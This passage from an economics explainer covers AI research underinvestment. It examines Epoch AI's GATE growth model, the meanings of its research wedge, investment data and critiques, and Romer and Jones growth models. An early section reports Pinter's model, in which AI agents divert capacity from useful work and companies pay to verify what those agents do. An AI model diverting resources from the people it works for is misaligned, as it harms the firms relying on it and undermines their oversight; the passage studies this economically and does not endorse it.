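- More AI capacity raises the demand for workers and hence wages. Useful AI work becomes less profitable, so the agents divert more.
- A higher risk of a common loss reduces the expected reward from useful work, which also encourages diversion.
- The additional diversion makes the common loss itself more likely.

In an economy with one industry, all three push investment above the level that is best for people. But the result can reverse with two industries. In Pinter's example, one industry makes devices and the other makes software. More AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. AI agents in software companies then do more useful work, and total diversion falls. Investors don't count this benefit either, so they install too little AI capacity in the device industry.

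Lacking direct measurements of how much capacity AI agents divert, Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest values for the one-industry case. Their central estimates implied little diversion and little additional danger. These estimates are weak evidence about real companies, but they illustrate that the theory alone doesn't establish that the risk is large.

### Different research rather than less

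A developer might spend the right total amount on research but choose the wrong projects. The following example compares two projects that cost 10 each.

| | Capability project | Safety project |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's return | 12 | 3 |
| Value to others that it doesn't collect | +6 | +17 |
| Profit taken from rivals | −4 | 0 |
| Expected harm to others | −10 | 0 |
| Value to society | 4 | 20 |
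| Wedge | 0.33 | 6.7 |

The developer funds the capability project and rejects the safety project, whereas a planner would spend the same 10 on the safety project. Together, the two projects have a social value of 24 and a private value of 15, which gives a wedge of 1.6. From that average, one would conclude that developers should do more research of every kind. A growth model with a single wedge, such as GATE, treats the two projects alike, so it might predict faster automation from a correction that would instead move money into safety.

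Some features of safety work make the case for this kind of shift plausible. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market in which one company provides an AI model to many firms, and its spending on safety protects all of them. The firms respond by spending less on safety themselves, but the combined protection does not fall. The benefit of the provider's safety work grows with the number of firms, so a provider that couldn't charge them for it would tend to do too little. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a similar argument about reliable tests of AI systems. Developers, customers and governments can all use a good test, but the organisation that pays experts to write and check it receives only part of the value. Both papers give theoretical reasons to expect too little of this work, but neither measures the shortfall.

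Spending more on safety doesn't automatically help. In Pinter's model, companies can pay to verify what their AI agents do. If they all verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the intended effect. A small coordinated shift of money from computing capacity to verification can still make people better off, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful production.

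Changing the mix of research may also be too weak a response if speed itself is dangerous. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the chance of catastrophe in the race from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The common rule lowers it to 4.1 per cent, mainly by giving safety researchers more time. They learn only about 1.6 times as fast with five times as much computing power, but the slower schedule gives them almost four times as long. This comparison depends on Gan's assumption that additional computing power has strongly diminishing returns in safety research. If AI systems could do much of that research themselves, extra computing power might do more to reduce the time needed.

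## How is underinvestment put into a growth model of automation?

In GATE, a social planner decides how much the world spends on AI research. Users can switch on a research wedge to bring that spending closer to what profit-seeking companies would choose. The size of the effect depends on where the wedge enters the equations, and Epoch AI has given conflicting descriptions of where that is. A wedge of 10 initially slows technical progress by 31 per cent under one description and by 5 per cent under another.

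### From investment to growth and back again

The core of GATE is a feedback loop. According to Epoch AI's documentation, investment pays for computing power, which is used to train and run more capable AI systems. These systems take over more of the tasks that people now do, so the economy produces more. Part of the extra output then pays for more computing power.

GATE measures computing power as effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If software efficiency triples, 100 chips do the work that 300 did before. Investors can raise effective compute by buying chips or by funding research into better chips or better software. Better software helps every chip already in use, whereas a better chip design helps only chips bought afterwards. About 30 per cent of chips wear out each year.

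Buying many chips at once is expensive, because new chip factories take about two years to build. With GATE's default settings, expanding the stock of chips by a fraction *x* in one year, before any wear out, multiplies the average cost of a new chip by

[(1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1] / (8*x*).

Expanding the stock of chips by 50% raises the price of each new chip to 3.75 times the normal level, and doubling the stock raises it to ten times. The planner can get around this bottleneck through research, which increases the work each chip does.

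The next step in the loop is automation. GATE ranks the tasks in the economy by difficulty and assumes that AI can already do the easiest 10 per cent. Doing all of them would require a system trained with 10^36.5 operations, about 60 billion times as many as the largest training run at the start of 2025. Letting the trained system work longer on each task can supply a factor of about 300 of this increase, so training itself would have to grow about 200 million-fold. The 10^36.5 figure comes from rough comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. With the default settings, automation starts to rise at about 10^30.6 operations, and each tenfold increase after that automates about another 15 per cent of all tasks.

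The rest of the effective compute runs AI workers. GATE assumes that matching one person takes 10^15 operations a year at the easiest task and 10^24 at the hardest. The world's starting supply of 10^28 operations a year could therefore replace ten trillion people at the easiest task but only ten thousand at the hardest, even if a system capable of the hardest task already existed.

GATE treats tasks as complements, so plenty of work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another. Suppose AI did unlimited amounts of a third of all tasks, with the same buildings and machines as before. Under the default settings, output would rise by half if the displaced workers did no other work, and would nearly double if they moved to the remaining tasks. GATE assumes by default that they move immediately.

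### Why the planner does more research than companies would

Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides effective compute between training new systems and running existing ones. A computer program searches for the choices, over many decades, that give an average household the highest lifetime welfare. In the model, the household values consumption about 5 per cent less for each year it has to wait.

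For most of these choices, a planner reasonably approximates a market. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, points out that the planner's solution would match the market's if markets were complete enough, except for the externalities of research. Markets are complete when people can trade everything that matters to them, including insurance against future risks. Companies in such an economy would pay the full cost of each chip and earn the full value of what the chip produces, so they would buy as many chips as the planner would.

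Research is the exception because developers capture only part of its value. GATE's planner counts the gains to all users and rivals. If those gains exceed the losses that developers impose on others, the planner chooses more research than a market would.

The planner's total spending on AI is far above real spending. With the default settings, *GATE* immediately assigns about 20 per cent of world output to AI. Research externalities can explain only part of the difference, because the planner is also certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

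### The research equation

For hardware and software, GATE adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. The hardware version is

*g* = *θ* × *H*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*.

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of hardware efficiency, *H* is the efficiency already reached, in calculations per year per dollar, and *I* is yearly spending on hardware research. A higher crowding exponent, *λ*, means extra spending speeds up progress more, and a higher fishing-out exponent, *φ*, means past progress slows further progress more. The constant *θ* scales the equation to match the rate of progress at the start of 2025. The software equation has the same form, with software efficiency *S* in place of *H*.

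The documentation gives these defaults:

| | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress at the start of 2025 | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| Research spending at the start of 2025 | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Crowding exponent *λ* | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Returns to research *λ*/*φ* | 5.2 | 1.25 |
| Greatest possible improvement | 100,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

A crowding exponent of 0.14 is very low. It means that doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10 per cent, and multiplying spending by ten speeds it up by 38 per cent. Epoch AI started from an estimate of about 0.4 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of the work that went into it. Epoch AI then multiplied this estimate by 0.35, because part of any extra spending raises the price of research instead of buying more of it. For example, salaries rise when developers compete for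 a limited number of researchers. GATE treats those higher salaries as a cost to society, although they are also income for the researchers.

The returns to research, *λ*/*φ*, are the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from a 1 per cent rise in research inputs. The hardware figure comes from comparing growth in computing power per dollar from 2006 to 2022 with growth in research spending. The software figure is less certain, because estimates for different kinds of software range from 0.5 to 3.

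The defaults in GATE's technical paper don't match these returns. With *λ* at 0.14, returns of 5.2 and 1.25 require *φ* to be about 0.027 for hardware and 0.112 for software, but the paper lists 0.077 and 0.32. Those values come from dividing 0.4, the exponent before the price adjustment, by the returns. The paper uses them with the adjusted exponent of 0.14, which implies returns of only 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software. After a tenfold improvement in software, the fishing-out effect slows further progress by 23 per cent with the documentation's numbers and by 52 per cent with the paper's. The documentation lists the returns as a setting, so the online version of GATE probably uses 5.2 and 1.25.

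Progress also slows as technology approaches its limits. GATE measures the remaining distance in powers of ten. Five are available for hardware and four for software, so a tenfold improvement cuts the rate of progress by a further fifth in hardware or a quarter in software.

The starting figure for software spending is out of date or too narrow. Epoch AI assumed 50,000 researchers with salaries of $100,000 each, which comes to $5 billion. OpenAI alone spent $19.18 billion on research in 2025. A higher starting figure would lower *θ*, because the equation still has to reproduce the same rate of progress, but it would not change the percentages calculated below.

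The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also reviewed GATE, doubted that it could represent AI systems that speed up research by becoming faster and more capable. Money is the only input to the research equation. Users can raise the exponent *λ* if they think AI will make research easier to expand, but it then stays fixed for the whole simulation.

### Three meanings of a wedge of 10

The research wedge, *ξ*, divides research spending in GATE's equation. With a wedge of 10, the planner expects $10 of research to do as much as $1 would do without the wedge:

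*g* = *θ* × *H*^(−*φ*) × (*I*/*ξ*)^*λ*.

This differs from the wedge in earlier sections, which was a ratio of social to private value. To compare the two, suppose that each extra percentage point of progress has a fixed value to society. Let *V* be the value of one unit of *g*, and write *k* for *θ* × *H*^(−*φ*), which does not change within the year. Society's net gain from research is then

*V* × *k* × *I*^*λ* − *I*.

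The planner keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value:

*λ* × *V* × *k* × *I*^(*λ*−1) = 1.

In units where the planner spends 100, the progress is worth 100/0.14, or 714, and the net gain is 614. A wedge of 10 could change this result in three ways.

**Partial capture.** A developer receives a tenth of the value of its research, which works as well as before. Replacing *V* with *V*/10 in the condition above multiplies spending by

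10^(−1/(1−*λ*)) = 10^(−1/0.86) = 0.069,

so spending falls by 93 per cent. The rate of progress is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.14, and 0.069^0.14 is 0.69. Progress therefore slows by 31 per cent. It falls much less than spending because, with such a low crowding exponent, the first few dollars of research do most of the work.

**Less productive research.** Everyone receives the full value of research, but research really does work less well, so that $10 achieves what $1 used to. Spending is now multiplied by

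10^(−*λ*/(1−*λ*)) = 10^(−0.14/0.86) = 0.69,

a fall of 31 per cent. Spending of 69 has the effect that 6.9 would have had before, so progress also slows by 31 per cent.

The planner mistakenly thinks that research has become less productive and cuts spending on it by 31 per cent. Because research is actually as productive as before, the rate of progress falls by only 5 per cent (0.69^0.14 ≈ 0.95).

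| Meaning of the wedge | Research spending | Rate of progress | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wedge | 100 | 100% | 614 |
| Partial capture | 7 | 69% | 484 |
| Less productive research | 69 | 69% | 422 |
| Mistaken belief | 69 | 95% | 609 |

Progress slows by the same amount under partial capture and under less productive research, whatever the value of *λ*. If $10 of research achieves only what $1 did before, progress is ten times as expensive. A buyer facing ten times the price buys as much progress as one who receives a tenth of the value. But society pays ten times as much for the same progress when research is less productive, so its net gain is smaller.

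The economics of research describes partial capture, in which developers keep only some of the value of their research. A model that instead makes research less productive gets the initial rate of progress right but overstates what society spends to achieve it. A model with a mistaken planner understates the externality's effect on both spending and progress. It also wrongly treats companies as mistaken, when a developer that expects to keep a tenth of the value of its research may be correct.

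These results apply to one moment, with a fixed value of progress. In a full simulation, the value of progress depends on how much of the economy AI has already automated, and lower efficiency this year leaves easier discoveries for later years.

### Which version does GATE use?

Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the wedge accounts for the possibility that developers don't capture all the value of their research and therefore invest less. They use a wedge of 10 in their simulations.

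In a footnote, the model's technical paper describes a planner who solves the model once with incorrect beliefs about the returns to research, then follows that plan even as research turns out to work better than expected. An appendix explains that the program first finds the best plan using the research equations with the wedge, then holds that plan fixed and calculates what happens with the true equations. The planner doesn't revise the plan every year because that would have required much more computing time.

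The documentation, by contrast, describes the wedge as making research less productive. Epoch AI notes there that its way of including the wedge "actually decreases the social returns to investment as well", and calls this "quite conservative". A mistaken belief would lower the planner's expectations but leave the social returns unchanged.

The documentation also gives an example in which a wedge of 5 means that research investments "are cut by 1/5th". With the default exponent, this wedge cuts spending by 23 per cent if it represents less productive research or a mistaken belief, and by 85 per cent if it represents partial capture. The phrase fits the 23 per cent cut better, unless Epoch AI meant that investment falls to a fifth of its original amount.

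The formula that Epoch AI printed for the wedge doesn't settle the matter, because it contains an error. Both the paper and the documentation give the effect of one more dollar of research on the rate of progress as

*θ* × *λ* × *H*^(−*φ*) × (*I*/*ξ*)^(*λ*−1).

Differentiating the research equation with *I*/*ξ* in it gives the printed expression multiplied by 1/*ξ*. Omitting this factor reverses the wedge's effect. Because *λ* − 1 is negative, dividing spending by 10 makes the printed expression 7.2 times as large, and a planner who followed it would spend 1,000 in the example above instead of 100. With the factor restored, a wedge of 10 lowers the return on one more dollar by 28 per cent. Epoch AI clearly intended the wedge to reduce research, so this is probably a mistake in writing out the formula. The same error in the program would have made research spending rise.

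GATE's code would show which version runs, but Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published it. Epoch AI's GitHub page lists ten of its 26 public projects, and GATE is not among them. No public copy seems to exist elsewhere.

Potlogea and Ho report that a wedge of 10 barely changes total AI investment in 2025. This is weak evidence for a 31 per cent cut in research spending rather than a 93 per cent cut, because if most of the investment goes on chips, even a 93 per cent cut in research might barely change the total.

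The online model gives research spending and efficiency for each year, so users could run a more direct test. They could put those numbers into the research equation without the wedge, allow for the technological limits, and compare the result with the model's progress figures. The two should match if the planner is merely mistaken. If research is less productive, the model's progress should be 28 per cent slower with a wedge of 10.

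### How strong is the setting?

If GATE uses a mistaken planner, setting the wedge to 10 cuts research by only as much as a true wedge of 1.38, which corresponds to a developer that keeps 72 per cent of the value. In general, the true wedge equals the setting raised to the power *λ*. The paper recommends settings from 2 to 20, with a default of 8. These correspond to true wedges from 1.10 to 1.52, with 1.34 at the default.

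To reproduce a true wedge with a mistaken planner, a user would need the following settings:

| True wedge | Setting needed |
|---|---|
| 1.17 (improvements in AI models, from OpenRouter sales) | 3 |
| 2.7 (listed American firms, 2013 study) | 1,200 |
| 4.2 (listed American firms, data to 2015) | 28,000 |
| 10 | 14 million |

The recommended range therefore covers the OpenRouter estimate but none of the estimates for listed firms. If GATE instead makes research less productive, a setting of 10 produces the right initial slowdown for a true wedge of 10, so users can enter an estimate of the true wedge directly.

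The crowding exponent matters as much as the choice between versions. The table shows the effect of a wedge of 10 under three exponents: the lowest Epoch AI considers, the default, and the Stockfish estimate before the adjustment for prices. Each cell gives the change in spending, then the change in the rate of progress.

| Exponent *λ* | Partial capture | Less productive research | Mistaken belief |
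|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | −91%, −14% | −14%, −14% | −14%, −1% |
| 0.14 | −93%, −31% | −31%, −31% | −31%, −5% |
| 0.4 | −98%, −78% | −78%, −78% | −78%, −46% |

An exponent of 0.4 would be more suitable if developers could expand research without driving up its price. That could happen if many more people trained as AI researchers over a decade, or if AI systems did most of the research themselves. Underinvestment would then slow progress far more than under the default, because the research that developers failed to do would have achieved more.

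With the default exponent and a mistaken planner, the initial effect on progress is small enough for errors in the calculation to hide it. GATE's program searches for the best plan by making repeated small improvements, and it can stop before finding it. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result changes a lot.

A model can represent partial capture simply and accurately by adding wedges in the form of taxes and subsidies, as Golub suggests. Economists often use such wedges to describe the gap between a planner's choices and a market's. For a true wedge of 10, the modeller would tax developers $9 on each dollar of research and return the money to households. Developers would then face ten times the cost and choose the same research as under partial capture. The tax would waste no resources because it only moves money.

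### What a single wedge leaves out

GATE's wedge is constant throughout a simulation, although the share of value that developers capture could change greatly over several decades. In the earlier example of an improvement that stays useful for five years, lengthening the developer's lead from 6 to 18 months lowered the wedge from 10 to 3.3. Under partial capture, this would reduce the initial slowdown in progress from 31 to 18 per cent. Leads might lengthen if a few developers came to own most of the world's computing power, or shorten if copying became easier.

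The model also uses the same wedge value for hardware and software, although the documentation describes the two wedges as separate additions. Chip designers probably capture more of the value of their research than AI developers do, because a rival needs access to an advanced factory to use a new chip design but may be able to use a new training method on the chips it already owns. If the wedge were 2 for hardware and 10 for software, progress under partial capture would initially slow by 11 per cent in hardware and 31 per cent in software.

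GATE applies no wedge to spending on chips. The planner may buy more or fewer chips when research looks less rewarding, but always counts the full social value of the computing power. Two effects from earlier sections would distort this spending. High profits at chip suppliers make computing power more expensive for developers than for society, so developers buy too little. The race described by the Bank for International Settlements leads companies to build too much. GATE includes neither effect, so it can't show whether they cancel out.

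GATE doesn't apply the wedge to training runs either, even though a finished model benefits people other than its developer. The model is worth more to users than they pay for it, and rivals can train their own systems on its answers. GATE's planner chooses how much computing power to use for training as if the developer received all of this value.

GATE does not separately represent the computing power that developers use for experiments. Greenblatt believes that developers use more computing power for research than for either training finished models or running them for useful work. GATE's starting value for software research spending is an estimate of salaries alone, so the wedge initially applies to only a small part of what AI developers spend on research.

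Finally, the recommended settings can't represent a market with too much research, because that would require a wedge below 1 and the range starts at 2. Golub doubts that AI companies do too little research. Firms may overspend to secure a monopoly, and they don't bear the full cost of the dangers that AI creates.

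## How far does underinvestment slow the predicted growth?

In Epoch AI's published simulations, growth speeds up dramatically with or without the research wedge. No published run shows output growth when only the wedge changes. A rough calculation from GATE's equations suggests that a wedge of 10 would lower a 20 per cent growth rate by 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on how the program applies it.

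### The default run and the tempered run

World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year. The March 2025 announcement of *GATE* predicted growth at 2 to 20 times that rate during automation. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho compared a default run with one that includes three obstacles to growth.

| | Default run | Tempered run |
|---|---|---|
| Research wedge | None | 10 |
| What investors believe | AI will certainly be able to do every task | There is a 50% chance that AI never gets past 30% of tasks |
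| Workers whose tasks AI takes over | Move to other tasks at once | Never move |
| Growth during automation | Over 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated | 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated |
| Explosive growth (over 30% a year) | With 50 to 70% of tasks automated | Around full automation |

A task counts as automated once AI systems can do it, even if people still do it. In the default run, world output grows by 23 per cent in 2027. The 12 per cent growth in the tempered run is similar to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Potlogea and Ho expected the three obstacles to slow growth more than they did.

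In the tempered run, investors doubt that AI will automate more than 30 per cent of tasks, but in the simulation it always does. Once it passes that point, they know that full automation is possible and invest accordingly. By 40 per cent automation, their earlier doubts matter only because they led investors to buy fewer chips and do less research.

### How much of the slowdown comes from the wedge?

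Preventing displaced workers from moving to other tasks could explain most of the difference between the two runs. Suppose AI can do a share *f* of all tasks in unlimited amounts, while the stock of buildings and machines stays the same. With GATE's default settings, output is then proportional to 1/(1 − *f*) if displaced workers do no other work, and to 1/(1 − *f*)^1.65 if they move to the remaining tasks. The table shows how much output rises when AI takes over another 5 per cent of tasks.

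| Share of tasks automated | Rise in output if workers move | Rise in output if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| From 30 to 35% | 13% | 8% |
| From 40 to 45% | 15% | 9% |
| From 60 to 65% | 25% | 14% |
| From 80 to 85% | 61% | 33% |

Default growth at 40 per cent automation is probably about 25 per cent a year, between the published figures for lower and higher levels of automation. If automation continued at the same speed but workers did not move to other work, growth would fall to about 14.5 per cent. The wedge and the investors' doubts would then explain only the remaining 2.5 percentage points of the slowdown. The table also shows that growth becomes explosive near full automation even in the tempered run, because each further step in automation removes a larger share of the remaining constraints on the economy.

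Comparing the runs at the same level of automation hides much of the wedge's effect, because less research mainly makes the economy take longer to reach that level. Potlogea and Ho don't report when the tempered run reaches 40 per cent automation.

GATE's equations give a rough estimate of the effect of the wedge alone. A wedge of 10 initially slows research progress by 5 per cent if the planner merely underestimates research, and by 31 per cent if developers capture a tenth of its value or research really is less productive. Suppose that without the wedge, hardware and software improve at GATE's starting rates, output grows by 20 per cent a year, and AI can do 40 per cent of tasks after five years. Chip purchases are the same in every case.

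| After five years | No wedge | Progress 5% slower | Progress 31% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, compared with no wedge | 100% | 85% | 36% |
| Tasks automated | 40% | 39% | 33% |
| Average growth a year | 20% | 19.3% | 15.8% |

Effective compute falls a lot in the last column, but automation falls much less because, in GATE, automating another 15 per cent of tasks takes ten times as much compute. The calculation leaves out the effect of lower output on chip spending, which would make the slowdown worse. But it also treats better chip designs as if they improved chips already in use, which exaggerates the slowdown.

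### Why total investment barely changes

In the default run, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and a wedge of 10 barely changes this total. When Potlogea and Ho also added the investors' doubts, initial investment fell from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, or from roughly $26 trillion to $16.5 trillion.

The wedge has so little effect on the total mainly because it applies only to research. Epoch AI hasn't published how the $25 trillion divides between research and chips, but it estimates that research made up about a third of actual spending at the start of 2025. If the planner's budget had the same proportions, a 31 per cent cut in research would reduce the total by 10 per cent, or about $2.5 trillion. If research were a tenth of the budget, the total would fall by only 3 per cent, which better fits the small change described. Most of the money probably goes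 on chips, although the planner might also respond to the wedge by moving money from research into chips.

The low crowding exponent, *λ*, also limits the damage to growth, because research spending has little effect on the speed of progress.

Doubts about automation reduce the value of both chips and research, whereas the research wedge does not change the value of buying chips. Potlogea and Ho explain the planner's huge budget by noting that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, much of which could go to AI after full automation. If full automation is ten years away and would be worth an extra $50 trillion a year, bringing it forward by one year is worth about $31 trillion today at a 5 per cent discount rate. If there is only an even chance that it will ever happen, the expected value halves to about $15 trillion.

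Even a large cut in the chip budget has a limited effect on growth, because rapid expansion is so expensive in GATE. The investors' doubts and the wedge together reduce total investment by three eighths. If the chip budget were cut by the same proportion, a budget that would have doubled the stock of chips in a year would still expand it by 84 per cent.

### Predicted and actual investment

Actual investment is growing quickly but remains far below the planner's choice. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The 2026 figures are forecasts, mostly by the companies, and the 2027 figures are the paper's own estimates.

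| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billion | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with American GDP | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Compared with American private fixed investment | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The spending is worldwide, so the percentages only indicate its scale. It also includes warehouses and other projects unrelated to AI, but leaves out the about $38 billion that smaller companies owning AI data centres spent in 2025.

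GATE's $25 trillion is about 66 times what the five companies spent in 2025. Adding the smaller companies' spending and Epoch AI's estimate of $105 billion for research reduces the ratio to about 48. The technical paper for *GATE* puts world saving at around 27 per cent of output, so the planner would put nearly all of that saving into AI. Even if the five companies kept doubling their spending every year after 2026, they would not reach $25 trillion until about 2031.

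Actual growth is also far below what the default run predicts. American output in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.2 per cent higher than a year earlier, and AI investment accounted for about a fifth of that increase. Potlogea and Ho themselves think it extremely unlikely that the world economy will grow by 23 per cent in 2027.

A growth rate near 3 per cent in 2027 would still be weak evidence against GATE's account of how automation raises output, because the predicted 23 per cent depends on enormous investment from 2025 that nobody made. The model clearly fails to describe how much people actually invest. Epoch AI tells users to expect this, because the program looks for the best possible plan from the first year and doesn't have to start near actual spending.

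### Could externalities explain the difference?

The research wedge can't explain a gap of this size, since it barely changes the total. A wedge on chips might have a larger effect, because data centre owners also create value that they don't collect.

GATE's cost formula shows roughly how large that wedge would have to be. When the stock of chips expands very quickly, the total cost rises with about the fourth power of the number of new chips, and the cost of the last chip with about the third power. If spending falls to a 66th, the cost of the last chip therefore falls by a factor of about

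66^(3/4) ≈ 23.

Companies would stop buying at that point if a chip were worth about a 23rd as much to them as to society. If we start instead from the $16.5 trillion that investors choose when they have doubts about automation, a chip would still have to be worth only about a 17th as much to companies as to society.

That is much larger than the 2.7 to 4.2 estimated for research at listed American firms, even though a competitor can copy an idea more easily than a data centre. The Bank for International Settlements' finding that AI firms invest too much would make the gap even harder to explain. However, the calculation holds the value of a chip fixed. If companies expect everyone else to invest little, they will expect full automation later, so a chip bought now is worth less to them. Even a smaller wedge could therefore have more effect than the calculation implies.

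Potlogea and Ho suggest several other explanations:

- Investors may expect governments to restrict the use of AI or to tax unusually high profits from it.
- Nobody knows how much it will cost to automate physical work, which requires robots.
- People may avoid risks they can't put a number on, assume that the future will resemble the past, or simply follow other investors.
- GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

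They can't tell which of these matters most. They still treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI development might do. But when a model's prediction is about 50 times too high, an error in the model is at least as likely an explanation as a mistake by nearly every investor in the world. For example, GATE assumes that AI can replace manual workers without robots, which may make early spending on chips look far more valuable than it is.

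### What actual investment implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction from GATE, starting with what companies are spending and asking how productive AI would have to become to justify it. They reason that companies spending this much would risk bankruptcy if their profits didn't grow to match.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so a moderate jump in productivity can cause a much larger jump in investment. Suppose a company has equipment worth 100 and normally replaces 20 of it each year. If it becomes 2.7 times as productive, it wants equipment worth 270. To get there in one year, it must buy 190, nearly ten times the usual amount. They spread the adjustment over several years and find that a jump in the AI sector's productivity to about 2.7 times its previous level would justify the investment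 expected through 2027.

By itself, that jump would add about 5 percentage points to American output by 2030. They then give another jump of the same size an even chance in each of two more years. If both happen, the total gain is 58 points and AI makes up 39 per cent of the economy. Over four years, these gains amount to roughly 1 to 12 points of extra growth a year. Even the low end is well above the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by 0.7 per cent over a decade. The high end is about half of GATE's growth rate for 2027.

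Externalities also affect what can be inferred about growth from AI spending. Companies invest according to what they expect to earn, so if users and rivals receive much of the benefit, AI will add more to output than the spending would lead us to expect. It will add less if companies are overbuilding in a race for market share. Companies may also be wrong about how productive AI will become.

### Objections to GATE

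In a review for Epoch AI, Golub recommended the paper for publication but asked for a fuller study of taxes, subsidies and other gaps between the planner's choices and a market's. Because this year's investment affects what the economy can invest later, Golub expected that such gaps could greatly affect when automation happens. Potlogea and Ho's later runs only partly meet this request, because their wedge applies only to research.

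GATE keeps constant how strongly a shortage of work on one task holds back the rest of the economy. Golub also considered this a significant limitation, because the strength of this effect will probably change as AI improves. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them.

Potlogea and Ho reply that even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration. This is convincing if workers can move to other tasks. With the tightest bottleneck that GATE allows, going from 40 to 45 per cent automation then raises output by 7 per cent instead of 15 per cent, which is still a lot. But if workers also stay in their old tasks, the same step adds only about 1 per cent, and output rises slowly until AI can do almost everything. The tempered run kept workers in place but left the bottleneck at its default strength, so it didn't test this combination.

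In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of world growth above 20 per cent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the GATE paper didn't change their minds. Benzell guessed that AI might be able to take over a quarter of all work without new physical equipment, and argued that two years is too short to build robots for the rest. GATE's own formula supports this doubt. AI would have to take over nearly half of that quarter of work in a single year to raise output by 23 per cent that year, even if every displaced worker found other work immediately.

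They also found it hard to make GATE produce slow growth. Even with the highest computing requirement for full automation that the online version accepts, growth reached 10 per cent a year by 2030. Fradkin shortened the range of computing power over which automation happens from 55 to 40 per cent of the distance to full automation, so that it starts later and proceeds faster. This modest change moved the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. Very little evidence exists about this setting, yet Epoch AI lists it among those that matter most, along with the total computing power that full automation requires and the returns to research.

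Benzell and Fradkin discussed whether AI companies do too little research and considered the same opposing forces as other economists. Fradkin guessed that companies' failure to capture the value of their research has a larger effect than racing. Benzell was more concerned about waste, since several laboratories train similar models while GATE's planner trains only one. To account for this, Benzell suggested dividing the planner's training compute by five. In GATE, that would reduce the share of tasks automated by about 10 percentage points, more than the 7-point reduction that a wedge of 10 causes after five years in the calculation above.

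Benzell's strongest criticism was that GATE's planner also decides how much the whole world saves. In practice, governments can borrow heavily, and automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Benzell had advised Epoch AI to let users choose the saving rate directly. That would also make GATE more useful for studying underinvestment, because users could start from actual spending and see what additional research would achieve.

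Other critics think GATE underestimates growth. Greenblatt doubted that the model could represent AI that speeds up research, and found its 95th-percentile scenario for fast progress much slower than Greenblatt's own median expectation. GATE also leaves out improvements AI might bring to technology outside computing. Benzell and Fradkin, who are otherwise sceptical of its forecasts, pointed out the same omission, noting that AI could make a factory more efficient without replacing anyone in it.

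Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE rules out a scenario that many AI researchers take seriously, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software while the rest of the economy changes little. In GATE, software could improve that quickly only if the economy were growing at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 per cent a year. They conclude that nobody should be nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen this century. If AI can speed up its own development in this way, research is much more valuable than it is in GATE, and society loses more from the research that companies fail to do than it does in any of these runs.

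## Does underinvestment delay faster growth or prevent it?

If developers always spend too little on research, growth might stay permanently lower than it would with adequate spending, or it might reach the same rate some years later. Economists have models that produce each outcome. Growth can look similar in both cases for the first ten years, so a ten-year simulation can't reliably show which is right.

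### Romer's model and Jones's model

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) divides trained people between manufacturing and research. Researchers design new kinds of equipment, and each design makes later researchers more productive. Knowledge grows at the rate

*g* = *δ* × *H*ᵣ,

where *H*ᵣ is the number of trained people doing research and *δ* is their productivity. A constant number of researchers therefore keeps knowledge growing at a constant rate. If a market employs half as many researchers as a planner would, its growth rate is half as high for ever.

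A market employs too few because the owner of a design collects only a share *s* of the extra output it makes possible, and nothing for helping later researchers. Under a common assumption about how people value future consumption (logarithmic utility), the two long-run growth rates are

market: *g* = (*δH* − *Θρ*/*s*) / (1 + *Θ*/*s*)

planner: *g* = *δH* − *Θρ*.

Here *H* is the total number of trained people, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *Θ* is the share of manufacturing pay that goes to trained people. Suppose that *δH* is 8 per cent, *ρ* is 2 per cent, *Θ* is one half and owners collect a third of the gain from their designs. The market economy grows by 2 per cent a year and the planner's by 7 per cent. After 50 years the planner's economy is 12 times as large as the market economy. If owners collected the whole gain, market growth would rise to 4.7 per cent.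 It would still be 2.3 points below the planner's rate because researchers aren't paid for the help their work gives to later researchers.

Underinvestment can even prevent growth in this model. If *δH* were only 2.5 per cent, the planner's economy would grow by 1.5 per cent a year, but the market economy would not grow because no private firm would find research worthwhile.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that models like Romer's don't fit the history of industrialised economies. They predict that more research brings faster growth. But as *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out, the number of researchers rose enormously over the last century and the growth rate did not. Jones therefore added the fishing-out effect, which gives the research equation that GATE adapts:

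*g* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*φ*),

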